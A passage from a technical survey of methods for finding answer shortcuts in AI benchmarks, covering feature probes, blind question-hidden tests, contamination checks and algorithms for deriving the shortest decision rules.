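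A researcher can find the floor by having the probe pick its highest-ranked option in each question and counting how often that option is right. An AUC doesn't measure this, because it compares answers from across the whole dataset, whereas a test-taker chooses between the answers to one question. The 68.9% on TruthfulQA isn't a floor in this sense either, because the probe classified each answer separately.

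The two hallucination benchmarks at the top of the table have different shortcuts. In HaluEval, the shortcut is almost entirely the difference in length that TurnTrout found. Removing the features related to length and word variety lowers the AUC to 0.544. In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features, so testing only length would have missed part of the problem.

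Shortcuts can also spread when developers reuse items. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval's question-answering part, and the probe reached an AUC of 0.971 on those items.

PIQA, at the other end of the table, has an AUC of 0.509. This is statistically distinguishable from chance, but a test-taker could gain almost nothing from it. With thousands of texts, even a trivial imbalance is detectable, so the size of the AUC matters more than its statistical significance.

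A benchmark with a low AUC can still contain shortcuts, because Namjoo and colleagues chose the six features with TruthfulQA in mind. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, but the word-based classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used labelled 67% of its hypotheses correctly. Many of SNLI's cues are particular words that none of the six features can detect.

### Words and word pairs

Researchers can run a regression on words without first guessing which features matter. The regression gives a weight to every word in the dataset, and often to every pair of neighbouring words, so it can combine thousands of weak cues.

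Pacchiardi and colleagues ran such regressions in October 2024 on 19 benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, moral judgement, causal reasoning and logic. Within each benchmark, every item had the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The probe received the full prompt, unlike in a partial-input test, but it could only add up weights for the features it found and could not work through an argument.

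Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 12 ways of counting words, word pairs and word fragments. A thirteenth set of features measured readability and variety of vocabulary instead. With three settings for the regression, this made 39 versions of the probe for each benchmark. Reporting the best of 39 scores would exaggerate what the probe can do, because some versions will do well by luck. So they divided each dataset into three parts. They fitted the probes on one part, chose the best version on another, and reported its score on the third.

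Because the benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers, they reported Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the probe's accuracy and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the accuracy expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. With two equally common answers, a probe that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

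Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a kappa of 0.2 as the threshold for a small but detectable effect, and nine of the 19 benchmarks were above it. Two of those, Corporate Lobbying (a legal task) and SpaceNLI (which tests inferences about where things are), were above 0.6. Single words were enough to reach that level on Corporate Lobbying, while the best probe for SpaceNLI also used word pairs. On several other benchmarks, kappa was close to zero or negative.

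The thirteenth set of features worked best on nine of the 19 benchmarks, ahead of every way of counting words, although the probe did not always predict the answers well there. A researcher who had tried only words and word pairs would have used a weaker probe on those nine.

A high kappa means that the wording of the prompts predicts the answers, but it doesn't identify a rule that a person could state or use. Deriving a short rule from the regression's thousands of weights is a separate task. A low kappa can result from too little data, since the regression needs many examples and two of the legal benchmarks had only 95 items. It can also result from the regression's inability to represent some very simple shortcuts. If the answer were "true" whenever the second sentence repeated the first, no individual word or word pair would predict it, though a program could check for the repetition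 in one line.

### Checking items against rules for exam writers

All of these probes look for patterns across a dataset, but teachers who write exams usually check questions one at a time against lists of known mistakes. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies one such list, 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams, to AI benchmarks. A language model judges whether a question breaks each rule, using a definition and six examples.

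Several of the rules are meant to stop the options from giving away the answer. Options should be similar in length and detail, and the right answer shouldn't repeat words from the question. One benchmark question is about what you do in the evening if you return to work in the morning, and the right answer, "leave work", repeats the word "work". Another rule is that the right answer shouldn't combine elements of the wrong ones. In one example, the options are "an abundance of fire", "absolutely zero snow outside", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from sky". Two options mention a large amount and two mention snow, but only the right answer, "a plethora of snow", mentions both.

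Balepur and colleagues checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 rules. Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks at least two. In the four benchmarks that draw on student exams, between 25% and 64% of questions did so. In the other eight, the share was between 77% and 100%. The worst was HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a program generated the wrong answers. Its questions broke about eight rules on average.

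Most of these violations are not shortcuts. In the eight benchmarks not taken from exams, the most common problems were questions that weren't fully stated before the options, implausible wrong answers and unclear language. Across all 12 benchmarks, ten language models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that bad writing confuses models more often than it helps them.

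Balepur and colleagues checked the verdicts against 8,042 human judgements. Of these, 3,419 were new labels for writing errors in the benchmarks, and 4,123 were existing labels for student exams. The rest were for two other checks, one for questions that appear online and one for shortcuts. One researcher labelled the benchmark questions, and a second relabelled 50 for each rule. The two agreed at least 85% of the time on every rule.

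The best single judge of writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels 82% of the time on the benchmark questions, compared with 74% for always answering "no error". On the student exams, it matched 86%, but always answering "no error" would have matched 93% because errors there are rare. Kappa is a fairer measure, and the model scored 0.53 on the benchmarks and 0.33 on the exams, compared with 0 for the constant answer. For the audit, Balepur and colleagues used the model with the highest kappa for each rule. They chose these models using the same human labels, so the models' measured agreement is probably somewhat overstated.

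Agreement also depends on the rule. For Command R, a model with downloadable weights, kappa was 0.94 for spotting "none of the above" and only 0.09 for spotting right answers that combine elements of the wrong ones. Kappa was 0.34 for equal length, though a program could apply much of that rule by counting characters, without a judge.

Correctly checking every question against the rules wouldn't settle whether the dataset has a shortcut. About 63% of the TruthfulQA questions broke the equal-length rule, but removing word count from the six-feature audit of the two-option version lowered the AUC by only about 0.005. Answer lengths often differ in TruthfulQA, but true answers are only slightly longer on average, at 9.4 words compared with 8.6 for false ones. Conversely, a true answer that begins with "no" breaks no rule, and this shortcut can be found only by counting such answers across hundreds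 of questions.

BenchMarker's separate check for shortcuts shows three language models only the answer options and asks them to pick an answer and guess the question. It flags an item only if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, they chose correctly in 83% of the items, but the check flagged only 6%. That 6% could be too low, since a model might work out the question from the options and still choose an answer because it begins with "no".

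## What does it show when a language model answers with the question hidden?

Simple probes find only the patterns that someone thought to measure. A language model can pick up many others, so researchers also use language models for partial-input tests, in which they hide the question or a picture and have the model answer without it. The share of items it gets right is its blind score.

Unlike a word counter, a language model can use information it learned in training. If it beats chance with the question hidden, the score alone doesn't show whether it used a cue in the wording, identified the right answer from knowledge of the subject, or was trained on the item itself.

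### Prompting a model with the options alone

The easiest method is to give an existing model the answer options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three benchmarks this way. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, perhaps because the machine-written wrong answers differ in style from the right ones.

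Models can also pick correct answers with the question hidden when the prompt includes no solved examples. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models only an instruction and the answer options. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of six benchmarks. The researchers left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse prompts without a question.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports a larger test on the Ukrainian judges' exam, where simple rules could barely predict the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that it would see four answers to a hidden legal question and should choose the likeliest. It saw the options for each of the 11,990 items eight times, in random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time.

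With the question hidden, the model answered 1,419 items correctly in all eight trials. A model guessing at random each time would do this on one item in 65,536 (4<sup>8</sup>), or about 0.2 items in the whole exam. Some orders of the answer choices came up more than once, and a model tends to give the same answer when an order repeats. Allowing for this raises the expected number to only 0.7.

However, the contrast between 1,419 and 0.2 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model could have a favourite in each set of options, for reasons unrelated to the law, and pick it wherever it appeared. It would then be right eight times out of eight on about a quarter of the items and never right on the others. The 1,419 items show that Haiku responded to the content of the options, not just their positions. The overall 38.3% is better evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones, because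 a model with arbitrary favourites would average 25%.

### Correcting for position

Most blind tests show each item only once, with the options in their original order, so a model's preference for one letter can be mistaken for an ability to infer the answer from the options. In the judges' exam, A is the right answer to 28.9% of the items, so a model that always chose A would get that score without reading anything.

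One remedy is to show each item four times, with the right answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn. The model that always says A is right every time in the first placement and never in the other three:

(100% + 0% + 0% + 0%) / 4 = 25%

A model that favors some letters over others, whatever the options say, also averages 25%. If it picks A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%, it scores 10% when every right answer is placed at A, 20% when every right answer is at B, and so on. These four scores add up to 100%, so their average is 25%. A reliably higher average means that the content of the options is helping the model.

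Ovcharov ran this test on 400 items with three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last option, scoring 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. But it averaged 35.7%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 showed almost no preference for any position and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, too close to 25% to distinguish from chance.

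Another correction takes less compute because it needs only one run per item. For each letter, the researcher multiplies how often the model picks it by how often that letter is correct. The sum of these products is the score the model would earn from its letter preferences alone, and the researcher subtracts it from the blind score. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind score of 29.2%, higher than those of several stronger models, but it answered A on 92% of items, and its letter preferences alone would earn 28.7%.

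Ovcharov applied the cheaper correction to 18 models besides Haiku. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points more than its habit alone would produce, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models scored at most 3.1 points more than their habits would produce. These figures probably understate the problem in the full exam, because they cover only the 8,128 items left after Ovcharov removed those that Haiku had most often answered correctly with the question hidden.

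The result doesn't depend much on how the prompt is worded. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.6's blind score on 400 items ranged from 46.3% to 52.4%, and Nova Pro stayed near chance.

### Fine-tuning a model on the options

A prompted model has had little or no chance to learn which patterns work on a particular benchmark. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, gives it that chance. The researcher trains the model on some items, with the question hidden and the right answer supplied, then tests it on others.

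In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, to choose answers from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's training set if there was one. If not, they used a random half of the test set for training and scored the model on the other half.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Fine-tuned model, options only |
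|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMMU-Pro tests understanding of images, yet the model got half of the items right without the image or the question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers. Those answers may have introduced new cues, since the model beat chance by 31 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 14 on MMLU.

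Fine-tuning can also reveal shortcuts that prompting does not. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce problems such as shortcuts. Prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better.

Some cues are easy to see once pointed out. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right answer lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. In a chemistry question, nine options give a number in joules per kelvin and the right answer is "0" with no unit. A model won't necessarily use the cue, though. Given the whole chemistry question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

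### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, apply the same idea to image and video benchmarks. Their Test-set Stress-Test hides the image or video but keeps the question and any answer options. It trains a model on the test set even when separate training data exists, because training data can reveal patterns common to all questions of that type but may miss quirks that developers introduced into this particular test set when they sampled scenes, filled in templates or filtered questions.

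Brown and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the test set with five-part cross-validation, so that each item is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. The bias score of item *x*, *s*(*x*), is the probability that model gives to the right answer. If the score is high, a model can probably answer the item without the picture. This takes about 20 minutes on four A100 GPUs for a benchmark of about 3,000 items.

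| Benchmark | Blind score before fine-tuning | Blind score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, where the gains are largest, use questions built from templates. Some of the gain comes from learning which answers are common. Always giving the most common answer scores 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench, in both cases more than the model scored before fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model beat these baselines by 30 and 22 points, so it must have learned more than which answers are common.

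The fine-tuned model's answers don't show which patterns it used, so Brown and colleagues also ran a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features they wrote by hand. These include the objects a question mentions and how often each object is the right answer in the training parts. The random forest runs without a GPU and ranks the features by how much they contribute. It scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly more than the language model, and 43.5% on VSI-Bench, well below it.

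On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the average size of the same type of object in the training parts accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 centimetres and vary by only about 3, so the average is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights average 72 centimetres but vary by 56, which makes them much harder to guess.

Other patterns are even simpler. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have an answer of three or fewer, so always answering "2" scores well. In CV-Bench's depth questions, "keyboard" and "clothes" are right whenever they appear as options. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, "clock" comes fourth in all 50 right answers that include it.

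Training on the test set shows that these patterns exist, but a model under evaluation might not know them, because it shouldn't have seen any of the test answers. Some can be learned from other data, though. Brown and colleagues found that a model also learned to answer VSI-Bench blind from separate questions made with the same templates.

*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a similar result on ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. The researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, even though those models were given the X-rays.

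### Is it a cue in the wording?

One way to check for a cue is to remove it and see whether the score with the question hidden falls. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from ARC, a set of school science questions. The hidden question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

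Another test uses a probe with no prior knowledge of the subject. Brown and colleagues' random forest uses only its features and the training answers, so its score of 75.5% on CV-Bench must come from patterns in the benchmark.

A fine-tuned language model's score is harder to interpret, because training may also teach the model to use what it already knows. Many options in TruthfulQA are complete claims, and Qwen3-4B may have recognized some of the true ones. But Chandak and colleagues got similar scores on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU from DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, so detailed knowledge is a less likely explanation for most of the score. DeBERTa failed to learn the benchmarks with ten options, so its results don't show whether knowledge explains Qwen3-4B's scores on those.

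### Is it knowledge of the subject?

One question in the judges' exam is which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong answers is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code could use that knowledge to answer with the question hidden, because they could recognize the first as a phrase from the law and the second as a distortion of it.

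Models that answer with the question hidden sometimes seem to use what they know about the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They then read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written before answering ARC items. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, noted what the options had in common, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question.

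When a model guessed the hidden question and then chose the right answer, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes some understanding of the subject, unless the model has memorized the item.

Written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. In one of three checks, Balepur and colleagues planted cues in the options, and the models' reasoning did mention them. But the text-only model in *MIRAGE* is a reason for caution, because it wrote explanations like those of models given the X-rays, though it had never been given one.

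Another test has the model judge whether each option is true without seeing the others. A model that recognizes true statements should be able to do this, but guessing the question or finding the odd one out requires seeing all the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger ran this test and converted the judgments into a score that could be compared with the usual one. For instance, a model got half a point if it called two options true and one of them was the right answer. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested scored higher with one option at a time.

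Whether knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, so a model can answer a question about how tall the refrigerator in a picture is without looking at the picture. Brown and colleagues call this a shortcut because their benchmarks are meant to test vision. On ARC, such general knowledge is much of what the benchmark is meant to test. A high score with the question hidden is less damaging there, although it still means the model didn't need to understand the question.

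Knowledge is the most plausible explanation for the best blind scores on the judges' exam. Rules based on length or position score only slightly above chance, and a search of Ukrainian legislation singles out the right answer for only about one item in eight. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% blind and about 96% with the questions. But a strong model might also be better at noticing subtle cues. Testing lawyers and people without legal training on the options alone would help tell these explanations apart, but Ovcharov did not test either group.

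### Is it memory of the test?

Benchmark items often end up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. A model that has seen an item might recognize its options and remember the answer.

Cao and colleagues argue that memorization is the main cause of high blind scores. Shuffling the options made almost no difference in their experiments, so position was not the explanation. When they kept each right answer but replaced the wrong ones with wrong answers from other questions on the same subject, Qwen2-72B's blind score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They took this to mean that the models had memorized particular combinations of options. However, replacing the wrong answers also removes any odd-one-out pattern and makes the hidden question harder to guess, so scores would be expected to fall even without memorization.

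Their stronger evidence comes from contaminating a model on purpose. They trained Llama 2 7B on the items from 15 MMLU subjects, then tested it with the questions hidden on those subjects and 15 others. Its score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it was trained on and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. In a similar experiment with Llama 3 8B and a Chinese benchmark, the scores rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on the material used in training and from 32.0% to 34.4% on other material.

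These experiments show that memorizing a test can produce a high blind score, but not that the released models got theirs this way. The model also gained nearly nine points on MMLU subjects it hadn't seen, which suggests that it learned something more general than individual answers.

Cao and colleagues then used blind answers to detect contamination. Their detector flags an item if the model picks the right option in at least two of four shuffled versions. They trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag items and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items it hadn't seen. The detector flagged 84.7% of the HellaSwag items. But Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 87% on HellaSwag items it had never seen, so the detector may have flagged many items because the model had learned HellaSwag's cues. Testing the detector on HellaSwag items left out of the training would show how often those cues alone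 trigger it.

Researchers can test for memorization directly by asking for something a model could only know from memory. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger showed models the question but replaced all four options with copies of the right answer, left them blank, or removed them. They then asked which letter was correct, which a model that had memorized the item could still answer. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and barely. The test would not detect a model that remembered the answer's text but not its letter.

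Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each item and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model can't derive their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Both may have seen some of the exam, which has been public since July 2024. But they did no better in the blind test on the items whose wrong options they could reproduce. The estimates are imprecise, and Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6, the model with the highest blind score.

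A model trained before the exam was published can't have memorized it. GPT-4o's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, and with the questions hidden it scored only 1.2 points more than it would have by just favoring certain answer positions. That could be because it hadn't seen the exam or because it is a weaker model. A cleaner test would give the same strong model newly written questions in the same style. If it still scored high with those questions hidden, memory could not be the reason.

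Memorization also can't easily explain the gains in the Test-set Stress-Test. If Qwen2.5-7B had memorized items before Brown and colleagues fine-tuned it, some of the benefit should already appear in its initial score. The 31-point rise on VSI-Bench came from training on items other than the ones it was scored on.

### Why a blind score is a lower bound

A blind score is only a lower bound on how well anyone could do without the question. For example, most models scored near chance on the same legal items, while GPT-5.6 got half of them right. Shashwat Goel (shash42), who worked on the study with Chandak, argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that developers should look for shortcuts even if current models don't use them. Once people optimize models for a benchmark, the models are likely to find whatever raises the score most easily.

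The score isn't a lower bound on the share of items that give away their answers, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to some items and guesses the rest, the share it knows is:

(blind score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the 39% on MMLU, this gives (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 19% of the items. For the 51% on MMMU-Pro, it gives about 46%. These estimates are rough, because a model may often rule out some options without being sure of the answer.

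Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger treat the scores models get with the question hidden as an initial upper bound on how much cues contribute. These scores are not a lower bound, because knowledge and memory can raise them too. The upper bound applies only to the models and prompts they tested, and a fine-tuned model could exploit the cues further.

A blind score also doesn't show how a model answers when it has the whole item. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares vision models' results on each question with and without the image. It tests whether the two are related by shuffling the blind results among the questions 999 times and comparing the real pairing with the shuffled ones. If they are related, models tend to get the same questions right with and without the image. Even then, the models may be using the image when they have it, because some questions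 are easy either way.

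## How is a decision rule reduced to its shortest form?

A rule such as "choose the answer that contains 'no', or else the shorter one" describes a pattern in two lines, and a person can apply it by hand. Testing a language model with the question hidden, or fitting a regression with 500 features, can show that a benchmark's items contain clues to the answers, but it doesn't show what the pattern is.

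The short rule usually scores somewhat lower than such a probe because it leaves out many weak cues, so researchers look for the shortest rule that keeps most of the score.

### Rules, lists and trees

A rule consists of one or more conditions and a label, as in "if an answer opens with a negation and has fewer than ten words, label it correct". In a rule set, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and an answer counts as correct if any of them applies. In a rule list, a program goes through the rules in order and uses the first one that applies, or a default label if none does. In a decision tree, the result of each test determines which test comes next.

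The size of a rule set or list can mean the number of rules or the total number of conditions. The example above is one rule with two conditions. Sizes are hard to compare between different forms. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, give an example with eight items and five yes/no features, A to E. The shortest list that labels all eight items correctly is:

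- if A, yes
- otherwise, if B, no
- otherwise, if C, yes
- otherwise, no

Its size is 7, counting one for each condition and one for each label. The shortest rule set has a size of 11, partly because no earlier rule has already covered the cases where A is true, so a rule about B needs the conditions "B and not A".

But Yu and colleagues require a rule set to contain rules for both labels. If every case not covered by a "yes" rule counted as "no", "A, or C without B" would be enough. That has two rules and three conditions, for a size of 5, or 6 if the default counts. Rule lists also take more effort to read, because each rule applies only where all the earlier ones did not. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) cites a user study that measured this effort.

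### Merging rules: the Quine–McCluskey method

When the cues determine the label exactly, the Quine–McCluskey method always finds the shortest rule set. The philosopher W. V. Quine published it in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956. Engineers use it to simplify logic circuits.

Suppose that each answer in a dataset has three yes/no cues:

- N: it opens with a negation
- H: it is hedged
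- S: it is shorter than the other answer

If 1 means yes and 0 means no, 110 is an answer that opens with a negation (N) and is hedged (H) but isn't shorter (S). Suppose that answers with the cues 111, 110, 101, 100 and 011 are always correct, and that answers with the other three combinations are always incorrect. Giving each correct combination its own rule, such as "if N and H and not S, correct", takes five rules with three conditions each, or 15 conditions in total.

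The method starts by merging combinations that differ in only one cue. Since 111 and 110 are both correct, S makes no difference to an answer that has N and H. A dash marks the cue that no longer matters. The same combination can take part in several merges.

| Combinations | Merged | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 111 and 110 | 11– | N and H |
| 101 and 100 | 10– | N and not H |
| 111 and 101 | 1–1 | N and S |
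| 110 and 100 | 1–0 | N and not S |
| 111 and 011 | –11 | H and S |

Merged rules can merge again if their dashes are in the same place and they differ in one remaining cue. Merging 11– with 10– gives 1––, and so does merging 1–1 with 1–0. The rule –11 has no partner, because no other merged rule has a dash in N's place. That leaves two rules that can't be shortened further, 1–– ("N") and –11 ("H and S").

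The remaining step is to choose the fewest rules that cover all five correct combinations.

| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| H and S | ✓ | | | | ✓ |

Only "N" covers 110, 101 and 100, and only "H and S" covers 011, so the rule needs both. It becomes "N, or both H and S", which has three conditions instead of 15.

Combinations of cues that never occur in the dataset can count as correct or incorrect, whichever makes the rule shorter. If no answer had the cues 011, "N" alone would be enough. The shorter rule might then fail on a dataset that does contain such answers.

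The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. Three cues have eight combinations, while 20 have more than a million. A rule can require, exclude or ignore each cue, so 20 cues also allow about 3.5 billion possible rules (3<sup>20</sup>).

Surface features rarely determine the label exactly. In the two-option version of TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues found the word "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. A rule based only on this word therefore can't label all of these answers correctly.

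### Allowing some errors

With noisy data, a longer rule list can nearly always remove a few more errors. To stop the list from growing, researchers add a penalty for each rule and look for the list with the lowest total:

*R* = error rate + *λK*

*K* is the number of rules, not counting the default, and *λ* is the penalty per rule. With *λ* = 0.01, each extra rule is penalized as much as mislabelling 1% of the items. The table compares three lists under three penalties.

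| Rule list | Error rate | Total, *λ* = 0.001 | Total, *λ* = 0.01 | Total, *λ* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 30% | 0.301 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Two rules | 28% | 0.282 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Ten rules | 25% | 0.260 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the two-rule list is best. Its second rule reduces error by two points and adds one point to the penalty. Going from two rules to ten reduces error by only three more points and adds eight to the penalty. A small enough penalty would favour the ten-rule list, and a large enough one would favour the single rule. The penalty reflects how many extra errors someone will accept to make the list one rule shorter, so no value is correct in itself.

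The word counts from TruthfulQA provide a real example. Half of the 1,580 answers are true, so a list with no rules, which labels every answer false, has an error rate of 50%. Adding the rule "if an answer contains 'no', label it true" correctly labels 195 of the true answers and leaves 741 of the 790 false ones correctly labeled. With 936 answers now labeled correctly, the error rate is 40.8%, and the total falls from 0.50 to 0.418.

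The word "nothing" appears in 61 answers, all of them true, so a rule for it could correct up to 3.9% of the answers, more than the 1% penalty for adding a rule. But "doesn't" appears in only five true answers and one false one, so a rule for it could correct at most 0.3% and would never be worth adding at this penalty.

### Finding the best rule list: CORELS

Trying every possible rule list soon becomes impossible. With 189 candidate rules, there are about 6.6 million ordered lists of three rules and 1.2 billion of four. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) describes CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest penalized total and proves that no other list does better. It avoids checking each list by ruling out large groups at once.

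CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it adds the errors that the list's rules have already made to the penalty for those rules. Later rules can't correct these errors, because only the first rule that applies to an item labels it. The sum is therefore a lower bound on the total for every list that begins with the same rules.

Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.30 and the penalty is 0.01 per rule. If a new list's first rule mislabels 29.5% of all items, every list that starts with this rule will total at least 0.305, so CORELS skips them all. If the first rule mislabels 28.5%, the bound is 0.295, and a list that stops there might still beat 0.30. Adding more rules would raise the bound to at least 0.305, so CORELS skips the longer lists.

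Other bounds narrow the search further:

- Always giving the more common of two labels is wrong at most half the time. With a penalty of 0.01, a list of more than 50 rules would cost more than that in penalties alone.
- Each rule in the best list must apply to at least 1% of the items, or removing it would lower the total.
- Lists that begin with the same conditions in a different order leave the same items for later rules, so CORELS extends only the most accurate order.
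- When items have identical features and different labels, every list must get some of them wrong.

The search ends when CORELS has examined or ruled out every list. On the public datasets that Angelino and colleagues tested, it generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was best within about ten minutes. For one dataset, of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list of three rules to predict who would reoffend within two years. The list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Short lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool.

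The proof of optimality covers only lists built from the candidate rules given to CORELS, scored on the data it searched and with the penalty the researcher chose. Researchers still have to use cross-validation to test whether the list works on new items.

### SAT solvers and column generation

CORELS chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules and penalizes the number of rules, not the number of conditions. Yu and colleagues instead build the rules during the search, using a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula with yes/no variables true or proves that none exist.

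The formula encodes a question such as "Is there a rule list of size 7 that labels every item correctly?" Some variables describe the list, for example whether its third position tests feature B. Others record what has happened to each item, for example whether an earlier rule has already labelled item 5. If the solver proves that no such list exists, the researcher increases the size and tries again. A version for noisy data allows errors and minimizes the number of mislabelled items plus a penalty for size.

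The length of these formulas grows in proportion to the size of the list times the number of answers times the number of features. For a list of size 20, 1,580 answers and 100 features, that product is about three million.

Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, make the problem smaller by returning to the two steps of Quine and McCluskey. A solver first finds, one at a time, all the rules that can't be shortened. A second program then picks the smallest group of them that covers every item. Each of the solver's formulas is much smaller because it describes one rule instead of a whole set. The method assumes that items with the same features always have the same label. Where they don't, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest using the majority label, which in a benchmark with weak cues could mean contradicting the answer key on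 a large share of items.

Dash and colleagues use column generation, which avoids listing all the candidate rules. The method starts with a few rules and finds the best way to combine them, temporarily allowing fractions of a rule because this makes the calculation much easier. The solution also shows how much the result would improve if a new rule covered particular items. The program uses this to search for a rule whose benefit outweighs its errors and its length, adds it, and repeats until no such rule exists. The fractional solution then gives a lower bound on the errors of any rule set within the size limit. Comparing a finished rule set with this bound shows how far it could be from the best.

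Dash and colleagues compared their method with three others on 15 datasets. Their method offered the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven datasets, and each of the others was best on at most two. But they could expect a proven optimum only for datasets with fewer than about two thousand items and a few hundred features. For larger datasets, they used time limits and random samples, so the results were not guaranteed to be optimal.

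Finding the best short rule list is NP-hard, as Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) note in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Pellegrina and Vandin instead look for a list that is very probably close to the best. They calculate how many randomly chosen items are enough for error rates in the sample to be close to those in the full dataset, then find the best list for the sample. This was up to 100 times faster than exact methods.

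Sampling helps when a dataset has very many items. A benchmark may have only a thousand items but several thousand different words, so the number of features is often the bigger obstacle. It makes sense to discard useless features before searching for a rule.

### Dropping features one at a time

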